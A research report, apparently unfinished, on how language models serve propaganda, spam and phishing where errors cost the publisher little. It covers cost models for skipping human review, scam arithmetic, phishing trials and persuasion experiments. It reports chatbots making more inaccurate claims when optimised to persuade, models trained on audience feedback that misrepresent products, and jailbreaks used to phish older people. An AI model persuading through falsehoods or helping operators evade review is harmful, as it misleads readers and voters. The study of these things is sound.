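# Language models where errors matter little: propaganda, marketing and the removal of human checks

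## What it means for a task to tolerate a model's errors

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar to the public. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. How much these errors matter depends on the use. A pharmacist who copies a wrong dose from a chatbot can injure a patient, while a spammer who fills a website with wrong facts about garden furniture may lose nothing.

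A common argument based on this difference is that people will first stop reading a model's output in uses where mistakes do the publisher little harm, and that abuse will be concentrated in the same uses. Propaganda, advertising copy and search spam are the usual examples. The argument is plausible, but "errors don't matter here" can mean several things, and a single example shows how they differ. A false sentence such as "This drug has never harmed anyone" could be spoken by a doctor in a novel, or it could appear in an advert, a propaganda post or the drug's package leaflet.

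### Why fluent text comes out false

Developers train language models to produce plausible text, "not true statements", as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in December 2022. Plausible text is often also true. The philosopher Sarah Fisher points out in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) that "The capital of France is Paris" appears in the training text far more often than the same sentence with Berlin, so the likely continuation is also the true one.

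Language models are least reliable on facts that follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The paper also proves that some errors of this kind are to be expected even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this method misjudges a share *m* of an even mix of true statements and random false ones, then the share of false statements among those the model writes is at least about 2*m*. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, usually small: the ratio of valid statements to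 erroneous ones, and a measure of how badly calibrated the model is.) A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the model judges birthdays missing from the training text badly and must therefore also make many errors when it writes them. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in that text, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this first stage of training.

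Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests for the slow progress, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right were better than half.

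Some newer tests do penalise wrong guesses. One of them, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), covers factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers. Earlier in 2026 the lowest rate it listed was 17%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the lowest is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because the company changed the set of questions.

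The hallucination rate leaves out questions a model answers correctly, so the share of all questions it answers wrongly is lower than the rate. A related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the company's description, the model answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest.

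Ordinary questions are easier than these, but chatbots still make errors on them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, and the chatbots answered many of them reliably. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it.

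### Tasks that suited an unreliable model

In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor thought even a 10% failure rate was too high for many applications. They doubted that people would soon use chatbots every day for learning or in place of search. They were wrong about that, but their list of three kinds of task for which a model was useful despite its errors has held up better.

One kind is work where the user can easily check the answer. Their example was debugging, because a programmer can generally confirm a fault once the model has pointed to it. They were more cautious about having a model write new code, because checking it might take longer than writing it by hand, and because an earlier study had found that the coding assistant Copilot produced insecure code 40% of the time. Another kind is work where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction. The last kind is work for which part of the training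 data acts as a source of truth, such as translation, since the web holds many pages in more than one language.

This list does not include propaganda or advertising. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned search spammers separately, saying that spammers were already using an older model, GPT-3, and were delighted to have ChatGPT. In the same passage, they rejected the prediction that misinformation would soon overwhelm the web.

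In propaganda, the truth is irrelevant only to the publisher, although many people file propaganda under the same "truth is irrelevant" label as fiction. Someone who reads in a propaganda post that a drug has never harmed anyone may badly want to know whether the drug is safe. When a doctor in a novel says the same thing, neither the novelist nor the reader treats it as medical advice. One reader objected beneath the newsletter that truth matters to good fiction too, but that reader meant truth about human life, not about a drug's side effects.

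### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Philosophers use "bullshit" as a technical term for what such a publisher produces. In his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, Harry Frankfurt contrasted the bullshitter with the liar. Both pretend to tell us how things are, but the liar hides an attempt to lead us away from the truth, while the bullshitter hides that the truth-values of his statements "are of no central interest to him". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes this passage. Bullshit can therefore be true. Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do.

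Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in 2024. In their abstract, which Language Log reprints, they say that the models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", and that "bullshit" describes the resulting falsehoods better than "hallucinations" does. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit to answer the objection that a program has no intentions and so cannot try to deceive anyone. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and soft bullshit does not. On their reading of Frankfurt, indifference to truth is just the lack of any attitude toward it, so a program without a mind is automatically indifferent.

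Fisher thinks this is too quick. The wind in the trees has no attitude to truth either, but it isn't bullshitting when it makes a sound like "shhh", because it is not a speaker and has said nothing. She proposes looking at the procedure instead of at attitudes. She says a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-word generation qualifies, so models can bullshit, but they don't have to. A system is not bullshitting in this sense if it compares a draft with reference texts before the user sees it, or if it fetches the statement from an outside source. This is so even if the statement is false or the source is poor, because her definition requires only that some check took place.

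Fisher gives the example of asking ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an event she had no reason to think had happened. In October 2023 the program produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, its reply to the same prompt was that no record of such an incident existed. Fisher adds that other users could still get false accounts with similar prompts, so the episode shows that a model can answer such a prompt without inventing a story, but is little evidence of how reliably ChatGPT did so at the time.

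Fisher's definition fits a person who asks a chatbot a question better than it fits propaganda. An operator who orders fifty posts claiming that a drug has never harmed anyone is not seeking facts, so the model's response is not mindless bullshitting as she defines it, and a built-in fact check would only get in the operator's way. Readers will still take the posts as statements of fact, but here it is the operator who is indifferent to the truth. The linguist Mark Liberman's summary of the debate on Language Log, "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", suits this case rather well. Better checking inside the models would therefore help the person asking about John Major but may not change much for the operator.

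### Truth, purpose and who pays

A text's truth is a separate question from whether it serves its purpose, and both are separate from who bears the consequences when it is wrong. The sentence about the drug is equally false in all four places, but whether it serves its purpose and who bears the consequences vary.

In the novel, the falsehood may serve its purpose perfectly by showing that the doctor is a fool, and it harms nobody. In the advert, it also serves its purpose if that purpose is to sell. Buyers who fall ill suffer first, and the company suffers later if a regulator or a court takes notice. Suppose the propaganda post comes from a government agency that is promoting its country's drug abroad under false names. The post works if people believe it. If they discover the deception, the agency loses an account that it can replace in minutes. The falsehood defeats the purpose of the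 text only in the leaflet, which is meant to tell patients about the risks, and there the manufacturer can expect lawsuits as well as injured customers.

A task's *error tolerance* is high when a wrong output does little harm to the person or organisation that publishes it. It is high for the propaganda post and very low for the leaflet. It depends more on the publisher's situation than on the kind of text. For example, a well-known drug company has more to lose from a false advert than an anonymous web shop selling the same pills. An output can also be wrong without being false. "Some patients suffered liver damage" may be true, but it would ruin the advert. A propagandist who cares little about facts may still care a good deal about a post that argues for the other side, or one in which the model declines to write what the operator ordered.

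*Third-party cost* is the harm from a wrong output that falls on readers, customers or the public and not on the operator. The novel and the propaganda post are both error-tolerant, but only the post has a large third-party cost. The same 2022 newsletter describes an early case. Users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, earn points and privileges by answering, and soon after ChatGPT's release they used it to generate and post thousands of incorrect answers. The answers were in the right style, so experts had to vet them before the site could remove them. A wrong answer did very little harm to the person who posted it, and most of the burden fell on the experts. Within a week the company banned such answers.

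### Two claims and a rival explanation

A *human check* means that a person reads an output before anyone publishes or acts on it, and can stop it. An editor who reads articles after they go online does not meet this definition, nor does an employee who reads everything but cannot hold anything back.

The first claim is that error-tolerant uses lose their human checks first. Checking a model's output takes time and money, and a publisher who loses little from a mistake has little reason to pay for it, though the decision also depends on other factors, such as how often the output is usable. If the claim is right, propaganda and spam should be published unchecked, while publishers with more to lose should keep their human reviewers. Evidence that propagandists still pay editors, or that work requiring accuracy goes ahead without human review, would count against the claim.

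The second claim is that misuse concentrates in the uses that tolerate errors. A model's errors can keep a pharmacist from using it without deterring a propagandist, so they give a relative advantage to people who do not care whether they are right. That advantage was large in 2022, and it shrinks as error rates fall, because the pharmacist can then use the model too. The second claim does not follow from the first. Plenty of error-tolerant writing, such as novels, harms nobody, and some misuse requires accuracy. For example, a forged invoice must have the right account number for the forger to receive the payment.

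People may also stop reading a model's outputs because a program checks them instead, whether or not the task tolerates errors. An *automated check* is a program that accepts or rejects an output without a person reading it. Software tests and the proof checkers of mathematics do this for work in which a single mistake can be fatal. They extend Narayanan and Kapoor's easily checked tasks to cases where a program does the checking in place of the user. If automated checks are the main reason people stop reading, human checks will disappear first where a program can most easily tell a good output from a bad one, and the harm an error could do will matter much less to the order.

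Advertising is a difficult case because there are two possible reasons why a company might run adverts without anyone reading them first. A mistake in one advert among thousands may cost the company little, and the company can also use click counts to select the adverts that work, whether or not they are true. The lack of review does not, on its own, favour either explanation.

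## When it pays to publish without checking: a cost model

The claim that error-tolerant uses lose their human checks first is partly about money. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated how often a language model has to produce something usable before it saves a propagandist money. He found that about one time in four is enough, provided that a person reviews everything. With one addition, the same arithmetic gives a rough test of when an operator would do better to publish the output without reading it.

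### Human writers and reviewed drafts

Musser considers an operator who needs many short social media posts. If people write all of them, each post costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts one person writes in an hour. At $5 an hour and ten posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents.

The operator can instead have a language model write drafts and pay someone to review them. The reviewer prompts the model, reads each draft and either rejects it or approves it, perhaps after a light edit. Suppose that this is *a* times as fast as writing from scratch. One person then gets through *aL* drafts an hour, and the labour for each draft costs *w*/(*aL*). Running the language model adds a cost *c* per draft. (Musser writes α for *a* and IC, for "inference cost", for *c*.) Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, so the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts, on average, to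 get one post. Reviewed drafts are therefore cheaper than human writing when

(*w*/(*aL*) + *c*)/*p* < *w*/*L*

Multiplying both sides by *p* and then dividing by *w*/*L* gives

*p* > 1/*a* + *cL*/*w*

The last term is the running cost of a draft as a share of the cost of a human-written post. It is usually small, and without it the condition is that *ap* is greater than 1. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, the language model saves money when more than one draft in five is usable.

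Public information about propagandists' pay is scarce, so Musser used wide ranges.

| Quantity | Symbol | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | *w* | $1.41 to $9.53 | Press reports and job adverts from Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour | *L* | 5 to 25 | Press reports on the same operations |
| Reviewing speed-up | *a* | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using code-completion tools |
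| Running cost per draft | *c* | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Prices in 2023, with a wide margin |

Most of the wage figures concern the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran large numbers of fake accounts. The lowest comes from Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit that offered a job to an undercover reporter in 2022. Cyber Front Z wanted 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the older company had asked its Twitter staff for five or six tweets an hour. These figures put the cost of a human-written post between 6 cents (the lowest wage divided by the highest output) and $1.91 (the highest wage divided by the lowest output), with an average of 44 cents across the ranges.

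Musser assumed that a post takes about 40 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill for text. At the rates OpenAI and Cohere charged in 2023, generating a post cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024. He raised the upper figure tenfold to allow for operators who run a language model on their own machines.

Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, reviewed drafts became cheaper than human writing at a usable share of 25%, and in 95% of the draws this threshold lay between 12% and 51%. The average roughly matches a hand calculation, in which the mean of 1/*a* over the range is 0.20 and the running cost adds about 0.04. With a usable share of 75%, the operator would save more than two thirds of the cost of writing, or about $3 million over ten million posts (95% range: $430,000 to $9.4 million). Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government.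 From the sizes of the data files that Twitter had released, Musser estimated that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than that by the end of 2021.

Nearly all the uncertainty about the 25% threshold comes from the reviewing speed-up, which nobody had measured for propagandists. A programmer accepting or rejecting a suggested line of code does rather different work from someone judging whether a tweet sounds like a retired nurse in Ohio. Still, the conclusion holds even if the speed-up estimate is off by a fair amount. In a plain-language summary for CSET, Musser noted that a language model with a usable share of 50% cost less than human writers in almost all the draws.

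Musser's figures cover only the cost of writing. Maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts, so cutting the writing cost by two thirds may reduce the total cost only modestly. Some operators may not be trying to save money. A government department whose budget grows with its staff has little reason to replace its writers, while a private firm that sells propaganda to governments has a strong reason to.

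AI companies can also raise an operator's costs by closing accounts that they catch producing propaganda. Rejected drafts add to the risk of being caught, because the company sees them too. Musser calculated that a 10% chance of detection per draft would remove the incentive to use a company's language model, if the only alternative were human writers. But an operator can download an open model, which no company monitors. If the open model were 90% as good as the company's, and more than half of each model's drafts were usable, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

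### The same sum at 2026 prices

Language models have become much cheaper at the lower end of the market. On OpenAI's 2026 price list, a million tokens of output cost $50 from GPT-6 Astra, $10 from GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna. A 40-token post therefore costs $0.002, $0.0004 or $0.00002, not counting the prompt or any reasoning before the answer. The top rate is not far below the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 when Musser was writing. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs less than half of that.

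Cheaper tokens make little difference to Musser's comparison, because labour was already most of the cost of a reviewed post. At the midpoints of his ranges ($5.47 an hour in wages, 15 posts an hour and a sixfold speed-up), the threshold is 19% with a running cost of one cent per draft and 17% with GPT-6 Luna.

The cost of a reviewed post relative to an unread one has changed far more. With the same midpoints and a usable share of 75%, a usable reviewed post cost about 9 cents at the 2023 price and costs about 8 cents now. Without the reviewer, a usable post would have cost a little over one cent in 2023, and with GPT-6 Luna and a 500-token prompt it now costs less than a hundredth of a cent. For $1,000, an operator can now get about 12,000 reviewed posts, or more than ten million usable unread posts mixed in with bad ones. An operator who wants as many posts as possible therefore has much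 more reason to drop the reviewer than before. One who needs a fixed number has hardly any more reason, because the saving is still only about 8 cents per post.

### Campaigns that only need volume

In 2023 Musser did not expect most propagandists to automate everything, because most campaigns depend on consistent, reasonably good posts. In a footnote, he made an exception for campaigns meant to distract. Their operators don't care about the quality of individual posts, and he thought the language models of the time might already be good enough to run without a reviewer.

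Suppose a local government wants to bury complaints about a collapsed bridge. A post about a flower festival helps by taking up space, and a clumsy post takes up as much space as a good one. The language model writes no better than before, but nearly all its posts are now usable, and the few failures do almost no harm. Musser's example was China, where one study he cites estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year.

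Before language models could help them, some operators had given up on writing good posts. Many of the posts in the Egyptian and Saudi networks that Twitter removed were automated quotations from the Quran. Musser expected a language model to improve the posts in campaigns like these but to have little effect on their cost.

An operator who replaces human writers completely only has to recover the setup cost. At Musser's averages, each unchecked post saves about 43 cents, so a system that cost $10,000 to set up pays for itself after roughly 23,000 posts. But some outputs can still hurt a distraction campaign. For example, a cheerful post about how well the bridge had been built would remind readers of the subject the campaign was meant to distract them from.

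### A rule for skipping the check

Musser's inequality compares reviewed drafts with human writing, so choosing between reviewed and unread drafts requires a different comparison. The rule below is a simple illustration made up for this report, not taken from Musser, and the losses in the examples are invented.

Let *r* be the review cost, meaning the cost of having a person check one output, and let *D* be what the operator loses by publishing a bad one. An operator who publishes everything unread loses (1 − *p*)*D* per output on average. An operator who checks everything pays *r* per output and, if the reviewer never misses anything, loses nothing else. The running cost is the same either way. Skipping the human check therefore pays when

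(1 − *p*)*D* < *r*

For a propaganda post, Musser's ranges give an average review cost of about $0.09. If 75% of outputs are usable, one in four is bad, and skipping review saves money as long as a bad post costs the operator less than $0.36. A post that everyone ignores probably costs less than that, but one that gets an account closed may cost more if someone on Musser's midpoint wage spent an hour building the account.

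A court filing costs more to check, and a bad one costs much more, since judges can fine lawyers for citing invented cases. Suppose checking a filing takes $100 of a lawyer's time, and a filing with invented cases costs the lawyer $5,000. Skipping the check then pays only if fewer than 2% of filings contain invented cases.

Under this rule, the decision depends on the ratio of *D* to *r*. The bad filing costs 50 times as much as the check, whereas a bad post at the break-even point costs four times as much. Error tolerance concerns only *D*, so it is an incomplete guide to where human checks will disappear. People may keep a cheap check in work where mistakes cost little, and drop an expensive one even where mistakes are serious. Skipping the check can also pay in any kind of work if the usable share is high enough. If only one filing in a thousand were bad, the lawyer in the example would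 spend $100 per filing to prevent an average loss of $5.

Musser counts a draft as usable if it needs only a light edit, but without a reviewer nobody makes that edit. If a third of the usable drafts needed one, the usable share without a reviewer would be 50% instead of 75%, and the break-even loss for the propaganda post would fall from $0.36 to $0.18. Reviewers also miss errors. A lawyer who catches only half of the bad filings provides half the benefit for the same $100, and skipping the check then pays if fewer than 4% are bad. *D* leaves out third-party cost because the operator doesn't pay it.

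### When one bad post exposes the rest

The rule also assumes that losses are independent, so that after a bad post the operator loses only that post, or perhaps one account. This is often false for a network of fake accounts. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Musser took these posts as a likely sign that people were using ChatGPT to write for the accounts, and it seems nobody had read them before they went out. Anyone who notices one such post can search for the same words and find other accounts in the network.

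Suppose that one output in a thousand contains a refusal, and that the operator publishes a thousand outputs unread. The chance that at least one refusal gets published is 63%. If the operator counts only the cost of replacing a single account, say 30 cents, the rule favours skipping the check. But if one refusal leads the platform to remove the whole network, and rebuilding it costs $10,000, the expected loss is about $6,300, compared with $90 to read all thousand posts.

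An operator could also avoid most of this loss without a human check by running a program that searches for common refusal phrases. This costs almost nothing, but it catches only the failures the program's author thought of. Other losses come from a shared cause, such as a badly written prompt that makes every post argue for the wrong side. An operator can find those by reading a few drafts at the start, so it may be worth paying someone to do that even when it isn't worth paying them to read every post.

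The risk of exposure also makes it harder to decide when a language model's output is reliable enough to publish unread. An operator who cannot tell in advance which outputs will be bad must either trust the model or pay someone to monitor it. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected models to become easier to use, more cost-effective and more reliable, meaning less likely to produce obvious errors. If they were right, monitoring will become harder to justify. For example, if reviewing a post costs $0.09 and publishing a bad one costs $1, checking stops paying for itself once more than 91% of posts are usable.

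The experiments available at the time measured average performance. Goldstein and colleagues describe one in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to 7,132 state legislators in the United States. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. This is a good result for a sender who wants replies, but much weaker evidence for someone who runs a covert network, because a model can do almost as well as students on average and still write one email in a thousand that exposes the sender.

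### Implausible messages that help the sender

A message that looks like a failure is sometimes worth more to the sender than a better one. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this argument in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), about emails that offer the reader a share of a fortune and later ask for money. He found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects them mentioned Nigeria as the source of the funds, and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Naming Nigeria seems foolish, since many people already associate it with this scam and the scammer could just as easily invent a Swiss address.

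Herley's explanation is that the first email costs almost nothing to send, whereas corresponding with the people who answer takes a lot of work. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious costs the scammer that work and pays nothing. Suppose that a share *d* of the people who receive the email would eventually pay, that each of them brings a net gain *G*, and that each of the others costs *C* if the scammer corresponds with them. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if

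*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the scam is profitable only when the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted correspondence. Herley thought the real share was far lower, perhaps one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The scammer therefore needs to avoid hearing from nearly everybody else, and an absurd first email does this at no extra cost because sceptical readers delete it.

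The absurd email can earn a scammer more than a plausible one. In an invented example, each person who pays brings in $2,000 and each wasted correspondence costs $20. If a plausible email draws replies from 80 people who would pay and 10,000 who would not, the scammer loses $40,000. If an absurd one draws replies from 50 people who would pay and 500 who would not, the scammer makes $90,000.

Under the skipping rule, the absurd email is a usable output, and a reviewer who made it more believable would harm the business. Other errors can hurt the business, since an email too garbled to understand also drives away the people who would have paid. The argument also depends on the correspondence being expensive. Herley gives ordinary spam as a case where an attempt costs almost nothing, so the sender has little reason to put anyone off. If a language model took over the correspondence, a scammer's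 costs would also fall, and the absurd story would be much less useful.

There is little direct evidence that the filter works as Herley describes. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted the emails people send but had no data on which ones succeed. Perhaps beginners with few resources send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely earn anything, while a smaller number of better emails bring in more. The arithmetic shows that an implausible message can be more profitable, but not that scammers write them for that reason.

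### What a human check added in a phishing trial

Applying the rule requires an estimate of how much a human check improves the result, which few experiments measure. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured it for phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a link or giving away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked, compared with 56% of those whose emails a person had checked and could edit.

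Emails by human experts also reached 54%, and an ordinary phishing email reached 12%. The check took about a minute per email even when there was nothing to correct. The checkers changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three quarters of these changes were minor, often a word or two. Heiding and colleagues concluded that human intervention was already becoming redundant because it added little for its cost. Several studies from the year before had found that language models needed human help to match the experts.

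The trial is too small to show whether checking helps. There were 25 fully automated emails and 26 checked ones, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about half a click. (The percentages don't quite fit these group sizes, but they would fit 14 clicks in each group if the sizes were swapped.) With so few people, the true effect of checking could easily be 20 points in either direction. The volunteers came from universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen their email. The result is consistent with checking having no effect, or having enough effect to easily justify a minute of somebody's time.

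Newer studies have mostly looked at other questions. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested emails written by language models on 108 older volunteers and reports that some of them clicked. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate such emails alongside real phishing emails, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people who knew that the messages were simulated what they would do with them. Ratings and stated intentions are not reliable substitutes for clicks. *SoK* (2025), a review of this research, points out that people who recognise a phishing email may still click on it. None of the three studies was designed to compare checked messages with unchecked ones, so the best estimate of what the check adds still rests on 51 emails from 2024.

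## Experiments on whether persuasive text needs to be true

How much model-written text a propagandist can publish without reading it first depends on how false sentences affect readers. If readers notice them and lose trust in the source, it may be worth paying someone to catch them. If false sentences work on readers as well as true ones, a model can make many factual errors and still produce a high share of usable text. Most researchers have studied this indirectly, by measuring how much a model's text changes people's opinions and then checking how much of the text was true.

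### Early tests with GPT-3

CSET's report *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on six kinds of disinformation writing. The model did best on short texts. Given tweets denying climate change, it produced more without further help. It also wrote posts in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement whose messages are so cryptic that a little incoherence hardly matters. It had limited success with short arguments meant to change people's minds. It did well at writing messages designed to set social groups against each other once a person had worked on the prompts.

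GPT-3 did less well on longer texts without human help. When CSET supplied headlines and asked for articles in the style of three newspapers, GPT-3 matched the style of the *New York Times* only 52% of the time, according to CSET's own classifier. An older model, GPT-2, did much better after extra training on the task. Results were also mixed when GPT-3 rewrote a news agency's story to give it a political slant. The main problems were style and coherence, and CSET did not grade the propaganda on whether it was true.

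In a survey experiment for *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had Americans read either news articles by foreign propagandists or articles by GPT-3 on the same themes, then asked whether they agreed with the main claim. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and more so when a person fluent in English edited the prompt, picked out the better articles or did both. Under some conditions, they were as persuasive as the propagandists' articles.

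Human review therefore helped in 2024, but the reviewer's job was to make the text more convincing, not to correct its facts. The experiment also can't show whether true articles would have been more convincing, because it used propaganda as the standard of comparison. Researchers had to count the false claims to find that out.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for it. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

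Telling the model about the participant added less than half a point, although many people had expected personal targeting to be the most dangerous technique. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, producing an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

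The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one to send. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. Several of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

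| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Automated choice of the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

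The third row shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Greater persuasiveness therefore doesn't always mean less accuracy, although it did in the most effective set-ups. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. The chatbots made 22 claims per conversation in this group, compared with the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Each of these conversations therefore had about six or seven inaccurate claims, while the average conversation had about one.

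These figures come from paid volunteers who were willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, and they don't measure the reach of real campaigns. They also overstate what a single post can do. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

### Conversations about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a similar pattern in elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. According to the abstract, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional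 video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Nature Asia (2025) reported that facts and evidence, for instance about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. But in all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models supporting the opponent, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Nature Asia also noted that the participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which is rarely true of people who see propaganda online.

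### Do the false claims do the persuading?

The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 British experiments made more false claims, which has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, since an invented statistic can be as striking as the writer likes. Or a model producing as many claims as possible may run short of true ones and add false ones that don't make the text more persuasive.

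Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large open model to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether lying helps. A second analysis used all the conditions in the study, which differed far more in accuracy. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This supports the second explanation, but it is a correlation across conditions, and some other difference between them could be masking an effect of inaccuracy.

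The follow-up *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave more detail on how people react to false claims. It set language models against crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its replies to match, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

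Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

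Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported in 2025 that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. The British studies support this, but neither tested it directly by giving one group true claims and another group false claims on the same issue. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

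### Models trained to win customers and votes

None of these experiments rewarded a model for lying, and choosing replies automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns from an audience over many examples. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics, writing campaign statements and turning news reports into social media posts.

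In the sales task, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty customers, each with a different biography. The customers read both pitches, commented on them and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the sales model on the winning pitches to make it more likely to write similar ones. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o compared the new pitches with the original product descriptions and flagged any that misrepresented the product.

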